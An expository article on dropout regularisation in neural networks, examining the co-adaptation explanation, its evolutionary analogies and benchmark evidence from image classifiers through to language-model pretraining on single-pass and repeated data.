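# Dropout and the co-adaptation of features: the explanation, the evidence and the missing proof

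## Dropout and the co-adaptation argument

Dropout is a method for training artificial neural networks. At each training step it switches off a random selection of the network's units, often half of them, and adjusts only the connections of those that remain. After training, the network runs with every unit present. Geoffrey Hinton, Nitish Srivastava and three colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They wanted to reduce overfitting, the tendency of large networks to do well on their training examples and much worse on new ones. They argued that ordinary training produces units that are useful only in combination with particular other units, which they called co-adaptation, and that these combinations fail on new data. Dropout, they argued, keeps them from forming.

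*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) still lists preventing co-adaptation first among the reasons why dropout works, without qualification. Specialists tend to be more careful. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) write only that dropout "is believed to" reduce harmful co-adaptations, and that theoretical explanations of its success "remain sparse".

### Hidden units, overfitting and risk

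The networks arrange their units in layers. A hidden unit, which lies between the input and the output, multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, a hidden unit comes to respond to some pattern in the input, such as a pen stroke in one part of an image of a digit, so Hinton and colleagues also call it a feature detector. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, backpropagation computes, for every weight, how the error on a few training examples would change if that weight changed slightly (the gradient). Stochastic gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

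Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, y for the correct answer, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. With n training examples, three quantities follow:

- training risk = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average loss on the training examples;
- test risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the expected loss on a new example from the same source;
- generalisation gap = test risk − training risk.

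In *Dropout*, Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) call the first two the empirical risk and the population risk, as most theorists do. For dropout, f is the network with all its units present, as it runs after training. The loss computed during training, while units are missing, is a different number.

According to Hinton and colleagues, a large network overfits because a small training set does not determine its weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples almost perfectly but give different predictions on new examples, and nearly all of them do worse on those than on the training examples. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), the longer journal paper by the same five researchers, explains that this happens because, with limited data, many of the relationships a flexible network can learn are accidents of the sample that do not hold outside it.

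The gap between training and test risk can shrink while the test risk rises, so a claim that a method "generalises better" depends on which of the two is meant. A network with a training risk of 0.01 and a test risk of 0.10 has a gap of 0.09. Another with a training risk of 0.11 and a test risk of 0.12 has a gap of only 0.01 but is the worse network. The original claim for dropout was that it reduces errors on test data, which is more useful than a smaller gap.

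### The dropout procedure

Let p be the drop rate, the probability that dropout switches off a given unit at a given step. Training then goes as follows.

1. For each training example, draw a mask: one random number mⱼ per hidden unit, equal to 0 with probability p and to 1 with probability 1−p, independently of all the others.
2. Run the example forward through the network, multiplying the output of each hidden unit by mⱼ/(1−p) before it goes to the next layer. Units with mⱼ = 0 contribute nothing. The units that remain form a subnetwork.
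3. Run backpropagation through the same subnetwork. The weights into and out of a missing unit receive a gradient of zero from this example.
4. Average the gradients over the few examples in the batch, update the weights, and go back to the start with fresh masks.
5. After training, stop drawing masks and use the full network.

The factor 1/(1−p) keeps the average amount each unit sends to the next layer the same as when no units are dropped. The multiplier mⱼ/(1−p) equals 1/(1−p) with probability 1−p and zero otherwise, so its average is 1. Its variance is p/(1−p), which is 0.25 at a drop rate of 0.2 and 1 at a drop rate of one half. Hinton and colleagues originally left the outputs unscaled in training and halved the outgoing weights at test time. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent, given suitable changes to the learning rate and the initial weights.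 Rescaling in training, called inverted dropout, is now the usual practice according to *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026).

In the dropout literature, p can mean the probability of either keeping or dropping a unit. Srivastava and colleagues use it for keeping, so their p = 0.8 is a drop rate of 0.2. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* mixes the two conventions by defining p as the probability of dropping a unit and then multiplying the outputs by p at test time, which is correct only when p = 0.5.

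One training step can be worked through in full on a small network with one input, three hidden ReLU units, and an output that is the weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. The input is 2 and the incoming weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, so the hidden units output 2, 1 and 2. The outgoing weights are 1, 2 and −0.5, so the three contributions are 2, 2 and −1, and the network's output is 3. If the correct answer is also 3, the squared-error loss and all its gradients are zero, so ordinary training would leave the network unchanged.

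If we now apply dropout with p = 0.5 and the mask removes unit 2, the other two units send doubled outputs of 4 each, and the subnetwork's output is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 2. The error is −1 and the loss is 1. The gradient for an outgoing weight is twice the error times the unit's doubled output, which is −8 for both units. Continuing the calculation one layer down gives −8 for unit 1's incoming weight and +4 for unit 3's. With a learning rate of 0.01, the outgoing weights move from 1 to 1.08 and from −0.5 to −0.42, and the incoming weights move from 1 to 1.08 and from 1 to 0.96. Unit 2's weights don't change. With the same mask, the subnetwork would now give 3.05 instead of 2, which is much closer to the target of 3. But the full network, which gave exactly 3 before, now gives 3.53.

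There are eight possible masks for three units. Before the update, they produce the following.

| Hidden units present | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 only | 4 | 1 |
| 2 only | 4 | 1 |
| 3 only | −2 | 25 |
| none | 0 | 9 |
| **Average** | **3** | **9** |

The average output is 3, the same as the full network's output, which is the purpose of the rescaling. The match is exact because the output unit only adds its inputs; with non-linear layers on top, it would be approximate. The average squared error is 9, although the full network makes no error. Dropout training minimizes this average error, called the dropout objective, so a network can fit its training data perfectly and still be far from minimizing the dropout objective.

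### How co-adaptation is supposed to arise

Co-adaptation originally described how a hidden unit depends on other units. Hinton and colleagues define a complex co-adaptation as one in which a feature detector is "only helpful in the context of several other ...". The words "several" and "specific" matter because every unit in a network works together with others, and the definition covers only those that need a particular group of units to be useful.

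In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues gave a gradient-based account of how units get into this state. In the three-unit network, the gradient for each outgoing weight contains the same factor, the difference between the output and the correct answer, which is the error left after all the units have contributed. Gradient descent therefore changes each weight in the way that best reduces this shared error, "given what all other units are doing", and one unit may end up correcting another's mistake. Unit 3, for example, contributes −1 when the correct answer is 3, so on its own it moves the output the wrong way. It helps only because units 1 and 2 together contribute 4, which is 1 too much.

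Units "rely" on each other only in a metaphorical sense. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* gives the usual textbook example, in which one neuron specialises in vertical lines and a neighbour comes to depend on it for recognising the digit 1. If the two neurons are in the same layer, no connection joins them. Any dependence between them comes from the shared error, because during training the neighbour's weights received corrections only for the cases the line detector did not already handle.

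The argument is that such arrangements fail on new data because training has fitted the parts to each other only on the training examples, and the more parts that must fit together, the more likely a new example is to disrupt one of them. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. Unit 3 helps on new examples if units 1 and 2 still overshoot there and does harm if they don't, which depends on the data.

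With dropout, any partner may be missing at any step, so a unit that only corrects a particular partner will often be correcting an error that is not there. In the worked step above, unit 2 was absent, the negative contribution of unit 3 pulled the output below the target, and the update weakened that contribution. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a unit trained in this way must perform well in many different contexts. The lecture slides of Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues' course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* add a point that summaries usually leave out. A unit that has to work with very many sets of other units will tend to do something that is both individually and marginally useful, meaning that it adds to what the other units already achieve. We should therefore expect each unit to adapt to what the others usually do, rather than to what a particular few always do, but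 not to become independent of them.

### Sex, conspiracies and naive Bayes

The co-adaptation argument came before the evidence for it and was the motive for building dropout. The Korean blog post *제프리 힌튼* (2016) reproduces Hinton's answer to a question on Reddit about how he arrived at dropout. Around 2004 the tellers at Hinton's bank kept changing, and he supposed that the bank moved them because fraud would need cooperation between employees. He thought that removing a different random set of neurons on each example might likewise "prevent conspiracies". His first try, by his account a sloppy one, did no better than the standard method of keeping the squared weights small. He dropped the matter until 2011, when the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou gave a talk in Toronto about the purpose of sexual reproduction.

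Papadimitriou's subject was the mixability theory, which he, Adi Livnat and their colleagues had published in 2008 and 2010. Sexual reproduction has long puzzled biologists because it breaks up successful combinations of genes. According to the theory, breaking them up is its function, because selection then favours gene variants (alleles) that do well in many combinations over those that do superbly in one. The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates this with two genes, A and B, each with three variants, and the following fitness for each combination.

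| | with B1 | with B2 | with B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |

The fittest combinations are A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so they take over in an asexual population, which copies whole combinations. But A1's average fitness over its three possible partners is 4, while A3's is 4.67. When each generation reshuffles the partners, A3 and B3 prevail, although top fitness falls slightly. Hinton and colleagues drew the parallel with dropout, arguing that achieving a function in several alternative ways that each need a few co-adapted genes is more robust than achieving it in one way that needs many, even if each alternative is less than optimal.

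The biological theory has its own open questions. The evolutionary biologist Sean Rice thought it was probably only part of the explanation, since sex also helps by producing new combinations faster than mutation does. The more important difficulty is that the theory concerns a different kind of generalisation from the one a network needs at test time. In *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020) simulated populations of 2,000 individuals with two alleles at each of up to twenty genes. With sixteen genes, one generation tested only about 4 per cent of the possible combinations. Even so, the allele that was better across all combinations, including the untested ones, gained more ground in 58 per cent of trials when its advantage was about 1 per cent. With an advantage of 8 per cent or more, and with random drift removed from the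 simulation, it did so in 98 to 100 per cent of trials. This shows generalisation from tested partners to untested ones. In a network, the equivalent would be that units trained in some subnetworks also work in subnetworks that training never drew. At test time, however, all of a unit's partners are present and the examples are new.

Hinton connects sexual reproduction to dropout through the idea of a changed environment. According to the abstract of his talk, reproduced in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015), sex makes organisms robust because several small groups of genes come to perform each important function, so a change in the environment need not disable all of them. For a neural network, new test data correspond to the changed environment. The comparison is plausible, but it needs evidence of its own.

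Srivastava and colleagues make the same kind of argument with an analogy to conspiracies. They suggest that ten conspiracies of five people each are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy that needs fifty people to play their parts. If each person independently plays their part with probability 0.9, the big conspiracy succeeds about once in 200 attempts. Each small one succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is above 99.9 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues grant that a big conspiracy can work well with stable conditions and plenty of rehearsal, which is roughly how they see a network on its own training set. However, the calculation assumes that people fail independently and at random, which describes dropout in training much better than it describes a trained network on a new image.

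Hinton and colleagues describe naive Bayes, an old classification method, as a familiar, extreme case of dropout. It trains each input feature separately to predict the class and multiplies the predictions together at test time, so no feature can adapt to any other. Logistic classification instead trains each feature to work well alongside all the others. Hinton and colleagues note that naive Bayes often works much better when there is very little training data. With enough data, though, adaptation between features is an advantage. For example, a naive Bayes classifier that sorts news stories treats "Hong" and "Kong" as independent pieces of evidence and counts the same fact twice, an error that joint training would correct. The comparison therefore supports a claim about scarce data and does not show that less co-adaptation is always better.

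### Why not simply copy the units?

A network could survive missing units without learning better features by keeping several copies of each unit. With a drop rate of one half, five copies all vanish together only once in 32 steps on average. Srivastava and colleagues anticipated this objection and called copying a poor solution, for the same reason that replica codes are a poor way to deal with a noisy channel. A replica code protects a message by sending every symbol several times, which uses up capacity. Better codes reach the same reliability with less redundancy by letting each transmitted symbol carry information about many parts of the message. By analogy, a layer of 1,000 units with ten copies of each feature has only 100 different features, and a layer whose units overlap in more varied ways should do better.

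That shows copying is wasteful when there is much to represent, but not that gradient descent avoids it. Under dropout with p = 0.5, a single unit that contributes 2 to the full network contributes either 4 or 0 during training, with a variance of 4. Two identical units that contribute 1 each have the same average but a variance of 2, so copying directly lowers the average loss when there are units to spare. In the three-unit network, the average loss over the eight masks is lowest when each unit contributes 0.75, which reduces it from 9 to 2.25. The units no longer correct one another, as the co-adaptation account predicts, but all three now do the same job, and the full network outputs 2.25 when the answer is 3. Duplication has no downside here because a single training example gives the network only one thing to learn, so this is weak evidence about large networks on real data. It does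 show that units can stop correcting one another without learning better features.

### The argument in three steps

The explanation consists of three claims, and each could fail while the ones before it hold.

The first step of the argument is that dropout makes a unit's partners unreliable. This is true by construction, because each unit is dropped independently with probability p, so all the units in a given group of k are present with probability (1−p)ᵏ. At a drop rate of one half, a group of five is complete in one training step out of 32 on average, a group of ten in one out of 1,024, and a group of fifty practically never. This applies only during training, since every unit is present at test time.

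**The second step is that training with dropout therefore produces less co-adapted units.** This is a claim about the solutions gradient descent finds, and it does not follow from the masks alone. Srivastava and colleagues introduced it with the words "We hypothesize", although Hinton and colleagues had already treated pictures of learned features as confirmation. Arora and colleagues argue that dropout does prevent co-adaptation, contrary to the claims of Helmbold and Long (2017). Settling the question requires a measure of co-adaptation, which the original definition does not supply because it relies on vague words such as "helpful" and "several".

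The third step in the argument is that less co-adapted units generalise better. This claim risks being true by definition. *Understanding Dropout*, an early theoretical paper, describes the aim of the method as preventing "the co-adaptation of feature detectors, or overfitting", as though the two were the same. If they are, the explanation is only that dropout reduces overfitting because it reduces overfitting. For the claim to have content, co-adaptation must be observable in a network without looking at its test error, and lowering it must lower the test risk. Fewer errors on test data do not establish this, because dropout also adds noise to every layer, shrinks the units' contributions, and trains a very large family of subnetworks whose predictions the full network roughly averages. Any of these might account for the benefit, whether or not the units had become less dependent on one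 another.

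## What dropout does to training error and test error

The first evidence for dropout was a set of error rates on standard benchmarks. Hinton and colleagues started with MNIST, which has 60,000 small grey images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The best published result for an ordinary network was 160 test errors, excluding networks that used distorted copies of the training images, built-in knowledge about images, or pretraining (earlier training on the images without their labels). With a drop rate of 0.5 in the hidden layers, their dropout networks made about 130 errors, and about 110 with a random 20 per cent of the input pixels also dropped.

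Dropout then improved results on speech, photographs and news text. In the table below, the CIFAR-100 and house-number results come from Srivastava and colleagues, and the rest come from the 2012 paper.

| Data set | Task | Test error without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | recognising the sounds of speech | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 16.6% | 15.6% |
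| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Street View House Numbers | digits in photographs | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| ImageNet 2010 | photographs, 1,000 classes | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Reuters | news stories, 50 topics | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Dropout removed about an eighth of the errors on TIMIT and ImageNet and a seventh on CIFAR-100, but less than a twentieth on Reuters, which had 201,369 training documents for its 50 topics.

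### How well matched the comparisons were

The MNIST comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because the new networks also differed from the older one in other ways. The older network, which made 160 errors, had two layers of 800 units. The dropout networks had up to 2,000 units in a layer, trained for 3,000 epochs (passes through the training data) from a very high initial learning rate, and had a cap on the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector (max-norm regularisation).

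For speech and photographs, Hinton and colleagues did train a network without dropout, but they chose an architecture that favoured dropout. They tried many architectures and kept the one that scored best with dropout on validation data, then measured the effect of dropout on the test set. A network without dropout might have done better with another architecture. On TIMIT, the gain from dropout also depends on the baseline. The fall from 22.7 to 19.7 per cent is for a pretrained network of four layers. For a pretrained network of eight layers, Srivastava and colleagues list a smaller fall, from 20.7 to 19.7 per cent.

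A convolutional network with dropout won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-five error of about 16 per cent, against about 26 per cent for the best methods built on standard vision features. Those methods were not neural networks, so the difference does not show how much dropout contributed.

Two MNIST experiments come closer to a proper control. In one, Hinton and colleagues pretrained a network five times and finished training each with and without dropout. Every run with dropout made fewer errors (77 to 83) than any run without it (88 to 103). In the other, Srivastava and colleagues trained a single architecture with three hidden layers using several regularisers (methods for limiting overfitting), tuning the settings of each on validation data.

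| Regulariser | MNIST test error |
|---|---|
| L2 (keeps the squared weights small) | 1.62% |
| L2, with an L1 penalty on absolute weights late in training | 1.60% |
| L2, with a penalty that keeps most units inactive | 1.55% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% |
| Dropout and L2 | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm | 1.05% |

With L2 regularization, the network makes 162 errors on the 10,000 test images (1.62 per cent). The best combination, max-norm with dropout, makes 57 fewer. Max-norm alone removes 27 of those errors, and adding dropout removes the other 30. Max-norm caps the weights and does not make a unit's partners unreliable, yet it accounts for almost half of the improvement. It probably also accounts for some of the original fall from 160 errors to 110.

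The effect of dropout also depends on which layers use it. On CIFAR-100, dropout in the fully connected layers alone lowered the error to 41.26 per cent, while dropout in every layer lowered it to 37.20 per cent. On house numbers, the corresponding errors were 3.02 and 2.55 per cent. The extra gain may seem odd because the lower, convolutional layers have few weights and should not overfit much. Srivastava and colleagues proposed that dropout in the lower layers feeds noisy inputs to the layers above, which keeps those layers from overfitting. Their explanation does not mention co-adaptation.

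Srivastava and colleagues also trained one large network on random samples of between 100 and 50,000 MNIST images. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images. The gain then grew with the amount of data, peaked and declined. They suggest that a large network can memorise a few hundred images despite dropout's noise, while with plenty of images overfitting is no longer a problem. The result fits poorly with the comparison to naive Bayes, which has its greatest advantage when data are scarcest. Dropout can still help on a small data set. On a genetics task with 2,932 training examples, a network with dropout scored 567 bits on a measure of prediction quality, compared with 440 for a network that relied on early stopping and 623 for a Bayesian neural network, the best method.

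### Training error usually rises

Dropout lowers the test risk only if it narrows the generalisation gap by more than it raises the training risk. We should expect the training risk to rise, because dropout training minimises that risk plus a penalty, which the next section derives.

Arora and colleagues show this exchange most clearly, using a simpler model than a deep network. The task is to predict unseen ratings in a dataset from the film recommendation site MovieLens, which contains 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users. The model gives each user and each film a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products to predict the rating. Each product corresponds to a hidden unit, and dropout removes products at random during training. The length of the lists is the factorisation size. The table gives the test error (root mean squared error, averaged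 over 50 runs) for three of the five sizes tested.

| Factorisation size | No dropout, last step | No dropout, best step | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8041 | 0.7938 | 0.7805 | 0.7850 | 0.7991 | 0.8186 |
| 70 | 0.8315 | 0.7897 | 0.7899 | 0.7771 | 0.7763 | 0.7833 |
| 190 | 0.8473 | 0.7844 | 0.8069 | 0.7879 | 0.7772 | 0.7720 |

At size 70, plain training ends with an error of 0.8315, and dropout with p = 0.3 ends with 0.7763. Because plain training overfits, Arora and colleagues also measured its error at the best possible stopping point, which they found using the test set and which nobody could know in practice. That error was 0.7897, still higher than dropout's. Choosing the best drop rate from the table also uses the test set, but only to choose among four values. With p fixed at 0.3, dropout has a lower error than plain training with ideal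 stopping at every size except 30.

In the training curves for size 70, plain training reduces the training error fastest. Raising the drop rate leaves a larger training error but a smaller gap between training and test error. The gap is smallest at p = 0.4, but the test error there is 0.7833, worse than at p = 0.3, because the loss of fit outweighs the narrower gap. The effect is stronger at size 30, where p = 0.4 does worse than plain training with no precautions against overfitting. A larger model can lose more fit before its test error rises, so the best drop rate climbs from 0.1 at size 30 to 0.4 at size 190.

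Neural networks behave in much the same way. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the drop rate in a large MNIST network, the test error was roughly flat for drop rates between 0.2 and 0.6 and rose on either side. At the highest rates the training error was also high, so the network was underfitting. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained ViT-B, a transformer that processes images as patches, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Its training accuracy fell as the drop rate rose, while its test accuracy peaked at a drop rate of 0.15. Stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random, had a larger effect, raising ViT-B's training loss from 2.255 to 2.817 and its test accuracy from 77.0 to 81.6 per cent.

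Most software records the training loss while units or blocks are missing, so the recorded loss is the dropout objective, not the training risk. In the three-unit network of the previous section, the dropout objective was 9 and the training risk was 0. A rise in the recorded loss under dropout therefore exaggerates how much fit the full network has lost. Training accuracy can fail to show the loss of fit at all. Arora and colleagues trained small networks to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart. The networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy, yet the generalisation gap still shrank as the drop rate rose.

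Using dropout throughout training therefore usually raises the training risk, and it lowers the test risk only when there is enough overfitting to remove. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the best drop rate fell as they used more of the ImageNet data or a smaller model, and reached zero when the data were plentiful enough or the model small enough. They call a model overfitting if standard dropout improves its test accuracy and underfitting if it does not. This makes "dropout helps overfitting models" true by definition, so the evidence for the pattern has to come from the experiments that varied the amount of data and the model size.

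### Early dropout, which lowers the training loss

The exception comes from the same paper. Liu, Xu and colleagues used dropout only at the start of training ("early dropout") on networks that are small for ImageNet, with 5 to 20 million weights. The smallest vision transformer, ViT-T, gave these results, averaged over three runs.

| Dropout in ViT-T | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
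| None | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| p = 0.1 throughout | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| Early only | 74.3% | 3.394 |

Dropout throughout training lowered accuracy by six points. Early dropout raised accuracy by 0.4 points and also lowered the final training loss. This time the losses can be compared fairly, because both networks finish training with every unit present. The gain in accuracy is small but larger than the typical variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.14 points), and it recurs with two other architectures and with a longer training schedule that raised the baseline to 76.3 per cent.

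Their explanation concerns the direction of the gradient. Each training step uses a mini-batch, by default 4,096 images, whose gradient only approximates that of the whole training set. If successive batches pull the weights in different directions, many of the steps cancel out. Liu, Xu and colleagues noticed that ViT-T with p = 0.1 had smaller gradients than the same network without dropout, yet travelled further from its initial weights, as a person taking short steps in a straight line gets further than one who wanders. To check whether the steps really agreed more, they froze the network at various points in training, computed the gradients g₁, g₂, … of many mini-batches, and took the average over all pairs:

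gradient direction variance = average of ½ · (1 − cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. The result is 0 if all the gradients point the same way, about ½ if they are unrelated, and it would be 1 for a pair pointing in opposite directions. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, this variance was lower with dropout.

Mini-batch gradients can agree with each other and still point in the wrong direction, so Liu, Xu and colleagues also measured how far each one was from the gradient of the full network on the entire training set, using the same distance measure. Summed over the first 1,500 steps, this gradient direction error was 13.6 per cent lower with dropout for ViT-T, and it was lower in every other combination of architecture and optimiser that they tried. Dropout computes its gradients on subnetworks, and their average need not equal the gradient of the full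 network, so dropout introduces a bias while it reduces the variance. Early in training, the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. After about 1,000 steps, the gradients with dropout are further from the full-network gradient than those without, and they suggest that this may be the point at which dropout stops reducing underfitting and starts reducing overfitting.

Two of their checks support this account. Early dropout stopped helping when they doubled the batch size to 8,192, as expected if the benefit comes from correcting noisy batches, because a bigger batch is closer to the whole data set. It also did nothing for the larger ViT-B, which can fit its data without help. The timing fits less well. With 1.2 million images and batches of 4,096, an epoch has about 290 steps, so the first 1,000 steps take less than four epochs. The default setting kept dropout on for 50 epochs, and anything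 from 5 to 300 epochs out of 600 gave a benefit. If the measurements carry over to these longer runs, dropout was making the gradient error worse for most of that time. The gradient account may explain why a short period of dropout helps, but not why a long one does no harm.

Attempts to carry the result over to language models have mostly failed. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, trained models of about 50 million weights on a large collection of web text. Constant dropout of 0.1 raised the error on held-out text slightly, from 2.29 without dropout to 2.34. Lowering the drop rate steadily to zero over the first 5,000 steps gave a slightly better error of 2.26, but switching dropout off abruptly at step 5,000 gave 2.33. They regard the effect as weak. They also report that dropout raised the gradient variance throughout training, the opposite of what Liu,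 Xu and colleagues found. However, the formula printed in the STLM report averages a cosine term without the "1 −". If that term is a similarity and not a distance, a higher value would mean that the gradients agreed more, and the two findings would not conflict.

Hillier and colleagues tested one other explanation, that early dropout helps by giving the network a simpler task at first. They started with part of the network and gradually added the remaining units in a fixed order, with no randomness. This did not improve on training without dropout.

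### Language models that read each text once

Language models are trained to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) in very large collections of text, and pretraining, the first stage, has usually used each text only once. Drop rates fell as the collections grew. BERT and GPT-2 used a rate of 0.1, and the reports on the later LLaMA models mention no dropout.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether leaving it out is right. They trained two kinds of model from scratch with different drop rates:

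- BERT, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb collection, with p = 0 or 0.1;
- Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, on text from a collection called the Pile, with p = 0 or 0.3 and, for the larger model, also 0.15.

The models without dropout did better on every measure. They had a lower loss on held-out text. The Pythia models more often preferred the grammatical sentence in BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. BERT was better at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) after further training on that task, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Higher drop rates did more harm, and the 1.4-billion-weight model performed better at 0.15 than at 0.3. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training was also worse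 than not using it at all. This schedule ended dropout abruptly, which also worked poorly for Hillier and colleagues, so the result doesn't rule out a more gradual one.

These results fit the idea that dropout raises training risk in exchange for a smaller gap between training and test risk. When a model reads each text once, it computes the loss on each batch before it has learned from that batch, so the training loss is already an estimate of test risk. Dropout then has almost no gap to narrow and only worsens the fit. Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on in the later training for SQuAD and MNLI, where the models went through a small data set two or three times.

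They also tested how easily they could change a fact stored in a trained BERT. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a country, "has the capital", and a city. They shuffled the objects within each relation and tried to make the model give the new answers, including for held-out phrasings. One editing method, MEND, trains a small auxiliary network to turn a gradient into a precise change of the weights. Given enough editing steps, its edits succeeded more often in models pretrained without dropout (p < 0.0001 over five random seeds). There was no significant difference with ReFT, which alters a few directions in the model's internal activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

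Liu, Bauer and Manning explain the MEND result by co-adaptation. They reason that if dropout stops features from depending on each other, the model will build several independent copies of each fact, and an editor has to find and change all of them. They did not look for the copies, so this remains a hypothesis. The models without dropout were also better language models, which might have made them easier to edit for reasons unrelated to co-adaptation. If the hypothesis is right, dropout produces copies, which is hard to reconcile with the original argument that units would not simply copy each other.

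### Language models that read the same text many times

Good text is now scarce relative to computing power, so developers increasingly train on the same text repeatedly. This repetition has brought back overfitting and, with it, interest in dropout. Only some of the methods that go by that name drop units. Others hide or replace tokens in the input, or change how the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, divides a word.

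Dropout of units can still lower held-out error when training data is limited. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), Xue, Fu and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Google's T5 model on either about 34 billion tokens once or about 134 million tokens 256 times. Repetition lowered its accuracy on held-out text from 64.6 to 61.7 per cent. Of the common regularisers they tried, only dropout gave a substantial improvement. It also worked when they switched it on after the first few epochs, which keeps early learning fast, but larger models needed extra tuning. Hillier and colleagues found that a constant drop rate of 0.1, which had raised held-out error on their large web collection, lowered it from 2.26 to 1.88 on the much smaller Simple English Wikipedia. Accuracy on BLiMP rose from 65 to 69 per cent, but scores on four other tests hardly moved.

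Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over six tests of reasoning and language.

| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 46.83% |
| Token dropout | hides a random share of the input tokens | 47.98% |
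| Weight decay of 0.5 | shrinks the weights at each step | 49.95% |
| Unit dropout, p = 0.1 | drops units in the feed-forward layers | 51.30% |

Unit dropout outperformed standard training, though nearly half of its advantage comes from one of the six tests, LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. A drop rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high. In a separate experiment, dropout was applied to the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. A rate of 0.1 was enough to stop the loss on held-out text from rising, but it did not noticeably improve accuracy on the tests. So even within one model, stopping overfitting as measured by the loss did not make the model noticeably more capable.

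Dropout gives smaller gains when a model is already well trained. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued training finished models on a small set of mathematical texts mixed with general text. The model with 0.6 billion weights went through 20 million tokens of mathematics about 90 times. Without regularisation, its scores peaked early and then collapsed. Unit dropout postponed the collapse, but the model's best average mathematics score rose only from 44.52 to 45.00. Unit dropout made no difference at 1.7 billion weights (54.06 with and without it) and added 0.76 points at 8 billion. It also sometimes damaged existing abilities. In a similar experiment with computer code, the smallest model gained 1.67 points on programming, while its score for following instructions fell from 42.4 to 13.5. Their own method, which mostly hides tokens that the model predicts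 easily, gave larger gains in mathematics at all three sizes and largely preserved general ability.

Noise in the input delays overfitting as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model of 150 million weights on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its loss on held-out text reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose. When they replaced 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, the minimum fell to 3.841 and came at epoch 28. Blanking out the same share of tokens helped less (3.910). Studies disagree on whether noise can bring ordinary language models level with diffusion models, which learn by restoring text with many tokens missing. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that noise in the inputs or the weights improved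 the ordinary models but did not close the gap. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary model with unit dropout beat the diffusion model, which averaged 48.08 per cent.

The effect of randomly varying how the tokeniser splits words depends on repetition in the same way. Tokenisers build tokens by merging frequent pairs of characters, and BPE-dropout skips some merges at random, so the model sees the same sentence split differently each time. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested BPE-dropout on models with 45 million weights and no dropout of units. It raised held-out loss by 0.021 bits per byte at one epoch and 0.010 at four, but lowered it by 0.022 at eight and 0.154 at sixteen. They found that a second epoch is worth nearly as much as fresh text, which helps to explain why regularisation has so little benefit when repetition is light.

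Chai and Xiong also show why a narrow gap is poor evidence of generalisation. In some runs, they gave the model each portion of text several times in a row instead of once per epoch. This almost eliminated the difference between its loss on text it had seen and text it had not, but the model became worse on both, and its loss on unseen text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### Consequences for the co-adaptation argument

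Test risk was higher with dropout than without it for the Pythia and BERT models that Liu, Bauer and Manning trained, and for ViT-T with constant dropout. Either dropout does not reduce co-adaptation in such networks, or less co-adapted units sometimes generalise worse.

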